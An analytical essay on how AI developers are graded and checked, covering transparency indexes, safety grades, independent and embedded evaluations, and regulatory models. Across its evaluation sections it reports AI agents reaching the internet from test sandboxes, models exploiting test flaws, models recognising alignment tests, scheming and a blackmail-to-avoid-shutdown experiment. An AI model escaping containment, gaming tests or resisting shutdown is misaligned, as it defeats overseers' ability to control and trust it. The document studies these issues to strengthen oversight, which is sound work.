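For the Index's third edition, in December 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public material. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The researchers sent the results to the companies, which could correct or add to them. This raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company puts into the process.

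The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest mark in any edition, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each got 14. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. This fits the view that publication works when the audience can use the facts. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think this is because they want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

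IBM's result fits poorly with a simple version of unravelling. Its disclosures show that a company can answer nearly all the questions, so its silent rivals should look worse and feel pressure to follow. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, which suggests that most of them have instead become more secretive. But the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable, because in 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only 9 unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies.

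Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. In 2025 neither company disclosed the corresponding information about its new flagship model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the leading developers are disclosing less, and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

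Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the scored reports behind the 2025 edition, shows how the Index scores missing information. OpenAI earned a point on only one of the first 29 indicators, which deal mostly with data and computing power. The point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. The usual entry elsewhere is "Not disclosed", which scores zero. On energy use, however, a company could earn the point without giving a figure if it explained what information it lacked and why. This is a sensible response to Dye's problem, because it lets a company show that it lacks the information rather than being secretive about it.

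### Scoring the promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the commitments that developers had made to President Biden. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

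The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have guarded its model weights carefully and told nobody. Some companies may also have withheld security details for fear of helping thieves. A full score doesn't prove much either, because some of the wording is very loose. For example, one indicator is whether the company "advances" AI safety research, which a developer could satisfy with work that made little difference to its own products.

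Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and had no means of monitoring. They recommend that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The study has no second edition tracking the companies over time, so its scores can't show whether signing changed their conduct.

### Grading how safe developers are

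All these scores are for publishing information. A developer that tested its model and published alarming results would earn the same point on the Transparency Index as one that published excellent results. The AI Safety Index comes closer to grading safety. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. These areas include risk assessment, current harms and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

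No company got better than a C+. Eight developers appear in both indexes:

| Developer | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, 2026: information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | B− | D+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | B− | C | D | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− | C | D+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− | D− | F | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
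| Alibaba | 26 | D | C− | F | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | D− | F | F | F |
| xAI | 14 | D | F | F | F |

Every company in the table except Alibaba has a grade for sharing information that is at least as good as its safety grades, and usually better. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which is a good reason not to treat a high grade for sharing information as a sign of existential safety.

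Developers that publish more tend to get better safety grades, but the grading method would produce some of that pattern even if openness and safety were unrelated. The reviewers worked mostly from public information, so they would have had little evidence for giving a good grade to a careful but secretive developer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, are exceptions to the pattern. They got worse grades than Meta for sharing information but better grades for current harms, which are assessed partly through outsiders' tests of the models.

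The institute's judgments are also easier to dispute than a count of disclosures. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and a few indicators reward agreement with the institute's outlook. One gives credit for answering its survey. Another gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe, though a developer might reject that call and still run careful tests.

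Small changes between editions therefore mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The larger changes are more informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### Whether the scores changed anything

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The clearest effects of such ratings so far are on what developers publish. In 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for responding. Amazon's score rose from 12 in 2023 to 39 in 2025. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with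 prompting some of those disclosures.

The Safety Index has also led companies to answer questions. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five leading developers had taken part in its survey for the first time. Five companies also answered in 2026, though xAI was no longer among them. Companies that expect a bad grade have less reason to answer the survey.

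Examples of developers that became safer because of a score are harder to find. Meta's score rose partly because its safety framework became more detailed, but other developers were updating their frameworks at the same time, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Meta may have improved its framework because the law would soon require one, rather than to raise its score.

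Developers have moved in the other direction where safety would require a large sacrifice. According to the institute, the four developers with the highest grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

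A defender of publication could fairly answer that outsiders noticed the retreat only because the pledges were public, and that customers have had little time to respond. But this attention hasn't yet reversed the retreat. Anthropic still kept the top grade, so a customer who disliked the change would have had trouble finding a better-graded alternative.

The hygiene cards worked under easier conditions. A diner saw the grade at the door and could eat somewhere else that evening, and the grade came from an inspector who had been in the kitchen. But the people who grade AI developers work largely from the developers' own documents. The institute lists as a limitation that it can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

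## The view that safety claims need independent evaluation

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not solve the Future of Life Institute's problem, because outsiders still couldn't check many of the most important claims. Some details are confidential for good reason. A developer that published exactly how it spots people trying to build weapons with its model would teach them how to avoid detection. Other details would be safe to publish but mean little to most readers. Someone who learns that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks can't tell whether to worry without knowing how hard the tasks were, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

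Other industries let a few outsiders examine information that the public can't see. Companies show their accounts to financial auditors and let security specialists try to break into their networks, under agreements that keep the details private. The public sees only the conclusion, so it has to trust the evaluator's competence and honesty instead of the firm's.

### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

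Volkswagen's diesel cars show what an outside test can add. The company advertised them in the United States as clean, and they passed the official laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. In that test, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds while the car's wheels turned on rollers.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads. The council expected American diesels to do well, because they faced a stricter limit than European ones, and it hoped to use the results to argue for cleaner cars in Europe. The team loaded portable measuring equipment into two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California, taking one of the Volkswagens as far as Seattle. It published the results in May 2014. On the road, the Volkswagen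 Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected official tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software ran the emission controls at full strength only during a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

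Publication alone would not have exposed the deception. The procedure was public, and the cars genuinely passed. The team succeeded because it ran a test that Volkswagen hadn't prepared for. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same roads, which made it hard to argue that road tests were too harsh for any diesel.

An AI developer is harder to catch this way. The team needed no permission from Volkswagen to drive its cars, but an evaluator can examine a developer's internal test environment only with the developer's cooperation or under a law that compels access.

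### What a clean report is worth

How much a clean report should change a reader's mind depends on how often the evaluator would also give a false claim a clean report. Suppose that, before any evaluation, a reader thinks a developer's claim is 70% likely to be true, and that every true claim passes. Out of 100 such claims, 70 are true and pass, and 30 are false.

If 70 of 100 safety claims are true, an evaluator who passes all the true claims and catches 80% of the false ones will pass 76 claims. A claim that passes then has a 70/76, or about 92%, chance of being true. A second evaluator who catches only 10% of the false claims will pass 97, and the chance is 70/97, or about 72%. Both evaluators issue the same clean report, but the second one's report gives the reader almost no information, because 70% of the claims were true to begin with.

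This is an application of Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a belief when they get new evidence. If b is the belief before the report and c is the share of false claims that the evaluator catches, then

belief after a clean report = b ÷ [b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

| Share of false claims caught | Belief after a clean report, starting from 70% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% |
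| 10% | 72% | 32% |
| 50% | 82% | 46% |
| 80% | 92% | 68% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

The top row applies to the laboratory test of Volkswagen's software, because a car built to recognize the test passes every time. The right-hand column shows that a distrusted developer needs a much better evaluator than a trusted one does. Even an evaluator who catches 80% of false claims makes the distrusted developer only about as credible as the trusted developer was before any evaluation.

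A second evaluator helps if it uses different methods from the first. If each independently catches 80% of false claims, about one of the original 30 gets past both, and confidence that a passing claim is true rises from 92% to 98%. If the second repeats the first one's methods, it will probably miss the same six false claims and add nothing.

Evaluators can also reject true claims. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are false, and an evaluator catches 80% of the false ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It then rejects 24 false claims and 7 true ones. A rejected claim still has a 23% chance of being true, so a bad report isn't conclusive either.

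The share of false claims that evaluators catch affects whether firms lie, as well as whether people believe them. In the earlier example, lying was profitable if the chance of exposure was below about 20%. If nobody else is likely to expose the firm, lying remains profitable when an evaluator catches only one false claim in ten. But if the evaluator catches eight in ten and publishes the results, the firm can expect to lose much more than it gains by lying.

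### How to check a developer's claim

Imagine that an evaluator had gone to OpenAI in June 2026 to check whether agents in its cybersecurity tests could reach the internet.

The evaluator would first specify the claim. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later defined a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits all stated. By that standard, OpenAI's later statement that its models had no direct internet access is too narrow. "No agent can reach a computer outside the test environment by any route" is much better, because a single escape would refute it.

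Then the two sides would agree on the scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator could access. Black-box access only lets an evaluator send a model questions and read its answers, which would be useless here. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, but the weakness in this case was in the software around the model. The evaluator would need access to the sandbox itself, its network records and the people who ran it.

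Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes between reviewing how a developer carried out its own assessment and applying independent methods. The evaluator could read OpenAI's review of the sandbox and decide whether its conclusions followed. It could also run an agent in the sandbox and have it try to break out. The second approach has a better chance of finding a route that OpenAI's staff never considered, such as the service that supplied software packages.

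Interviews and internal records might have been even more useful. In May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. An evaluator who asked every team whether it had seen agents somewhere they shouldn't be might have learned in June what the company's leaders understood only in July.

The report would need to explain what the evaluator couldn't check. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes six kinds of context for such reports: who the auditors are, what they covered, their methods, the resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. These details can change how much a reader should believe the report. For example, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack, they couldn't question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the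 analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

The developer would normally see a draft before publication, so that it could correct mistakes and ask the evaluator to remove secrets. Even a correct report can go out of date quickly. OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, so a June report that found no problems would have described the old version. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

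### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues offer the fullest plan for this kind of work, which they call frontier AI auditing. They define it as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare a developer's systems and practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, because a developer can make truthful claims and still be careless.

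Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. An evaluator who studied only the models in the July attack could have learned that they were good at hacking without learning that an on-call team had seen an alert and let the run continue.

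Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence each audit can support. At Level 1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the highest level anyone in the industry had reached in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible, require the auditor to take even less for granted, and at Level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

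The scale is useful partly because it shows how much current audits leave unverified. A Level 1 auditor may be good at catching honest mistakes but poor at catching deliberate deception like Volkswagen's. A clean report should therefore reassure readers much more about honest mistakes than about deception.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at the research organization GovAI, examines what that access should mean in practice. In an embedded evaluation, evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

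A pilot in March had already suggested that the idea could work. One person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise was tiny, but Anthropic's own engineers had missed these flaws despite having every opportunity to find them.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make:

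| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what the agents can do; whether models pursue the aims their developers intend | All three, at a minimum |
| How to gather information | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
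| When to assess | At the developer's discretion, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, information security, independence, legal protection | All of these, in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
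| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then an oversight body; eventually a government body if these fail |

The most important recommendations concern access and publication. The developer would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. It would have a contractual right to redact the report before publication, but only to protect sensitive information, not to hide bad news. The evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

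A continuous presence also has a cost. Evaluators who work beside the same people for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. (Whether an evaluator can stay independent of a firm that decides whom to admit is a separate question.)

### Who chooses the claims

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, would organize the work around claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify what developers say about safety. Its concern is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

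- training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's controls;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so;
- the model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally;
- anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice if it planned to.

The third claim shows why this format is attractive. One clear record of an attempt would refute it, whereas no single observation could refute "our models are well aligned". But the claim is very hard to confirm, because an evaluator would have to know that the records were complete and that nobody had missed a subtle attempt.

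OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which have a lot in common with Apollo's, on September 22, 2026. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that combine many safety claims to show that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would also test safeguards against misuse.

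OpenAI and Apollo differ on who chooses the claims. OpenAI's assessors begin with a safety case that the company has written, while Apollo names four claims that every developer should have to defend. A developer that chooses its own claims can leave out the ones that are hardest to defend, much as a surgeon with a published death rate can turn away the sickest patients. OpenAI does say that assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it has missed, but whether they can do so depends on how much they are allowed to examine beyond the safety case.

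OpenAI also expects to divide the work among several assessors according to their expertise. This makes sense, since few organizations understand both biological weapons and network security. But in the summer of 2026 the warning signs were spread across teams, and OpenAI's leaders missed the pattern. Assessors who each saw one part of the company could have missed it too, so somebody would need to combine their findings.

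OpenAI offers "grey box" access for testing safeguards, which gives testers partial knowledge of how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues ask for the same access that employees have, and Apollo wants something equivalent. Partial knowledge is enough to imitate a well-informed attacker, but not to establish that a company's monitors cover all of its internal agents.

According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles would also give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A delay is reasonable for security flaws, because describing an unfixed flaw invites people to exploit it. But readers still need to learn that the flaw existed. If a report described only the repaired system, they would overestimate how careful the developer had been. Charnock and colleagues want reports to include any recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed,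 and the developer to publish its plans for responding. OpenAI has since agreed to let six people from Apollo examine the four claims over four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### Whether the tests are good enough

Critics, including some evaluators, object that good access doesn't help much if nobody knows how to test an AI system properly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford and co-wrote the GovAI paper, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems get more complex.

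Test results can change a lot with the setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how scores depend on the computing budget and on the harness, the software that gives an AI agent tools and keeps track of its work. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) instead of 10 million in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A developer could truthfully report the lower score and still mislead readers about what a determined attacker could do.

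An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how it is scored. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that claims about one model being safer than another are only as sound as the tests behind them. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported the company's warning that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice, and even on the order of the answers. A test with only one question per conversation can also miss how a model responds when a user works up to a dangerous request gradually.

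An AI system's abilities may not carry over to ordinary use, even when they have been carefully measured. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, cite a randomized trial by METR in which people took longer to finish software tasks when they used AI tools, contrary to expectations. Safety results might not carry over either. For example, a safeguard that stops an agent in a two-hour test may not stop hundreds of agents working together for a week.

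The most troubling problem for tests of honesty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where it understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. Good behavior from a model that recognizes a test is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A model may also learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which recognized laboratory tests because engineers wrote software for that purpose.

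Poor tests can cause false alarms too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticized many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one famous experiment, models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options until they did so. The researchers defend this as a way to discover what a model is capable of. It is a reasonable way to do that, but it doesn't show how often a model would blackmail people in real life.

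All of this makes the catch rate in the Bayes example hard to estimate. Redwood Research describes two ways to check whether an alignment test would catch a bad model. Researchers can find out whether the model could fool the test, or they can plant bad behavior in similar models and see whether the test detects it. Redwood concludes that neither method currently provides strong evidence. Planted behavior may be easier to detect than bad behavior that develops by itself.

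### What evaluators can still establish

Evaluators reply that these problems are a reason for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can inspect records of what agents did during real work, when they had less reason to think they were being tested. Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine the training process, including earlier versions of the model and the behavior that training rewarded. An evaluator might then discover that training had rewarded deception, even if the finished model behaved perfectly in every test.

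This reply is convincing about access but only partly answers the objection. Records of real work can be enormous, so evaluators may need AI tools to read them, and those tools would need evaluating too. A model that detects tests might also detect monitoring of its ordinary work.

The evaluators have a stronger case when a claim concerns the company rather than the model's inclinations. They can check whether a monitor covers every internal agent, whether anyone reads its alerts, or whether a sandbox has a way out, all without a mature science of AI behavior. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were productive because evaluators can demonstrate a vulnerability in a monitoring system. Even with weak methods, a confirmed escape route refutes the claim that a sandbox is sealed, though failing to find one in a short search is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

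Readers should give some weight to an evaluator's finding that a particular control exists and works, provided the evaluator had good access and tried hard to break it. They should give very little weight to a finding that a model would never deceive its developers until someone can show that the tests would catch a model that does deceive them.

Demonstrating a fault doesn't guarantee that the company will act on it. The West Virginia team published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after federal and California regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

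## The view that these pressures need law behind them

Volkswagen could stall the researchers, but not regulators who could keep its new cars off the market. Some people conclude from cases like this that reputation, publication and independent evaluation change a firm's conduct only when someone can impose a serious loss on it for ignoring them. They don't necessarily want regulators to do so often, and in the best-known version of this view, a regulator with severe powers will seldom have to use them.

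### Why a regulator should start by asking

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out this version in 1992 and called it responsive regulation. Regulators and academics had long argued over whether companies obey the law only because they fear punishment. Braithwaite had watched inspectors in coal mines and nursing homes, and he had seen some managers do expensive things simply because the law required them, in places where nobody had ever been prosecuted. Others did as little as they could get away with, and the same manager could be public-spirited one month and greedy the next.

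If a regulator starts with punishment, it insults the managers who would have cooperated, and they learn to hide problems and fight every case. But if it never punishes anyone, the greedy take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates until a firm cheats, then punishes the firm and forgives it once it complies. They picture the available measures as a pyramid, with persuasion, the most used, at the wide base and the most severe penalties at the narrow top.

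Chester Bowles, who headed American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat of punishing the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impression, but they illustrate how punishing a few firms could influence many more.

### One firm's way up the pyramid

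Under a hypothetical law, AI developers need a license and must seal the environments where they test dangerous models. An inspector discovers that one developer's test agents can reach the internet. A proper repair would cost 20 million dollars.

1. The inspector explains the danger and asks for a repair within a month. Most developers would comply at this point, but this one agrees and then does nothing.
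2. The regulator sends a warning letter with a deadline. The developer offers a cheap partial fix.
3. The regulator fines the developer 5 million dollars. The developer pays, because the fine costs less than the repair.
4. Prosecutors bring criminal charges, which put the responsible executives' own careers at risk. The developer's lawyers play for time.
5. The regulator suspends the developer's license, at a cost to the developer of 100 million dollars a month. The developer makes the repair.
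6. If it had still refused, the regulator could have revoked the license for good.

A developer that saw the suspension coming would have saved money by making the repair when the inspector first asked.

The middle steps matter because a drastic penalty for a modest offense is not a credible threat. Suppose revocation would cost the developer $1 billion, but it is the regulator's only penalty and the developer sees only a 1% chance that the regulator would use it. The expected cost is $10 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. If the developer instead saw a 50% chance of a month's suspension that would cost it $100 million, the expected cost would be $50 million, and the repair would be the better choice.

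Starting gently also helps the regulator find things out. Braithwaite saw mine safety managers take inspectors aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on a repair. In cases like these, the law gives more leverage to people inside the company who already want to act.

Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries. A government lets an industry police itself while making clear that stricter rules will follow if it does a bad job. The White House Accord relies on self-policing without a clear threat of stricter rules. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, the signatories would take their deadlines more seriously if Congress looked ready to legislate. This is consistent with research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who found that American companies kept promises to police themselves mainly when regulators were watching closely.

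*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of how to enforce regulations, but its influence doesn't show that it works. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite cites a systematic review of what deters corporate crime and more than 100 working papers, many based on qualitative evaluations. Such evidence makes it hard to separate the effect of the pyramid from the effect of inspecting more.

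The model also depends on the regulator and the firm meeting repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm the regulator will meet only once. The model is also poorly suited to irreversible harms, because a regulator that waits for a firm to misbehave before getting tough may act too late. For the most dangerous AI experiments, a regulator would probably have to start well above the base of the pyramid.

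### A regulator with a reputation of its own

The developer in the example will repair the fault early only if it expects the regulator to notice it and follow through. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Carpenter (2010) argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the limits on it.

Since 1938, companies have had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. The agency's standing rose sharply in the early 1960s because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the sedative thalidomide for sale in the United States without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress strengthened the agency further by making companies prove that their drugs worked.

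The power to refuse approval moves the burden of proof to the company. A regulator has to prove wrongdoing to fine a company, but the FDA can hold up a drug simply because it remains unconvinced. If a drug would earn $1.2 billion a year, each month of delay costs the company $100 million, so it will spend $30 million on an extra trial that FDA staff have only hinted they would like to see.

Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical review of Carpenter's book, opens with Kirk Raab, a young drug salesman, trying to cross an airstrip in Brazil to reach his plane. Raab argued with the soldier guarding it until the soldier pointed a rifle at him and released the safety catch. Years later Raab became president of Genentech, a drug company that needed the FDA's permission to sell its products.

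An agency's reputation affects how companies behave under the same law. A company might risk submitting a weak application to an agency it thinks careless, but not to one it thinks competent. Politicians also hesitate to overrule an agency that voters trust. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter attributed the public's trust in the FDA to a belief that it has kept people safe and generally "gets it right".

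An agency can lose its standing while keeping all its legal powers. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its outside advisers had found the evidence unconvincing. Three of the advisers resigned, and two large hospital systems, the Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, declined to give patients the drug. An agency can also rely too heavily on the firms it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After the plane's second fatal crash, in March 2019, regulators in most other countries grounded it before the FAA did, though they had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft.

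Fear for its reputation can also make an agency too cautious. Journalists can name the victims if the FDA approves a harmful drug, but few of the patients who die while it delays a useful drug will appear in the news.

The FDA has had strong legal powers throughout, so it is hard to say how much of its influence comes from reputation. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praised Carpenter's scholarship but found the book less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. A new AI regulator would in any case start with no record, like the newcomer in Shapiro's model. It might need years of good decisions before developers took its doubts as seriously as drug companies take the FDA's.

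### Three ways to put law behind evaluation

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, so several proposals leave the technical work to private evaluators. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers.) Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to carry liability insurance. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want developers to pay into a common fund that hires evaluators. They propose it as an industry scheme, but a law could make the contributions compulsory.

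| | Licensed private regulators | Compulsory insurance | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, from those with a license | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The fund |
| Who pays? | The developer, directly | The developer, through its premium | All the contributing developers |
| Who loses, besides the victims, if the evaluator is wrong? | The evaluator, if the government revokes its license | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | Nobody automatically, though the fund may stop hiring the evaluator |

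### Licensed private regulators

In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could require access to the cars' data and look for dangerous patterns, while the government counted accidents and revoked the licenses of regulators whose clients had too many. Hadfield and Clark think this would make up for two weaknesses. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and the industry bodies that have the skill have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

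The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply a version of this to the largest AI developers by requiring them to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the approach, praised the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. But it wanted the government to have more intermediate ways of making developers close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

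OpenAI supports a bill's requirement for independent audits of AI models but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such a law can serve a developer's own interests, because its rivals could no longer save time or money by skipping audits. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill was still in committee in September and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

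California adopted a gentler version that month, under which the state will accredit verification organizations but no developer has to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that if someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the accompanying law on registering auditors, said that industry can't be left to grade its own homework, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. However, developers that seek verification can still choose their own verifier.

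Weil considers this choice the main flaw in the approach. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a favorable credit rating, which pressured the rating agencies to be lenient. The threat of losing a license should counteract the same pressure on AI verifiers, but only if officials can recognize lax work. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger, citing the rating agencies and the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing as warnings.

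Officials can count car accidents but not catastrophes that have never happened. Hadfield and Clark discuss how a government might license evaluators who test whether models would help terrorists make biological weapons. They suggest that a group of experts judge whether an evaluator's methods justify "high confidence" in a model. Their suggestion is sensible, but it brings back much of the government's need for expertise.

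The small number of developers makes verifiers even more tempted to be lenient. If five verifiers shared the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, each would have about two clients and could hardly afford to lose one.

### Compulsory insurance

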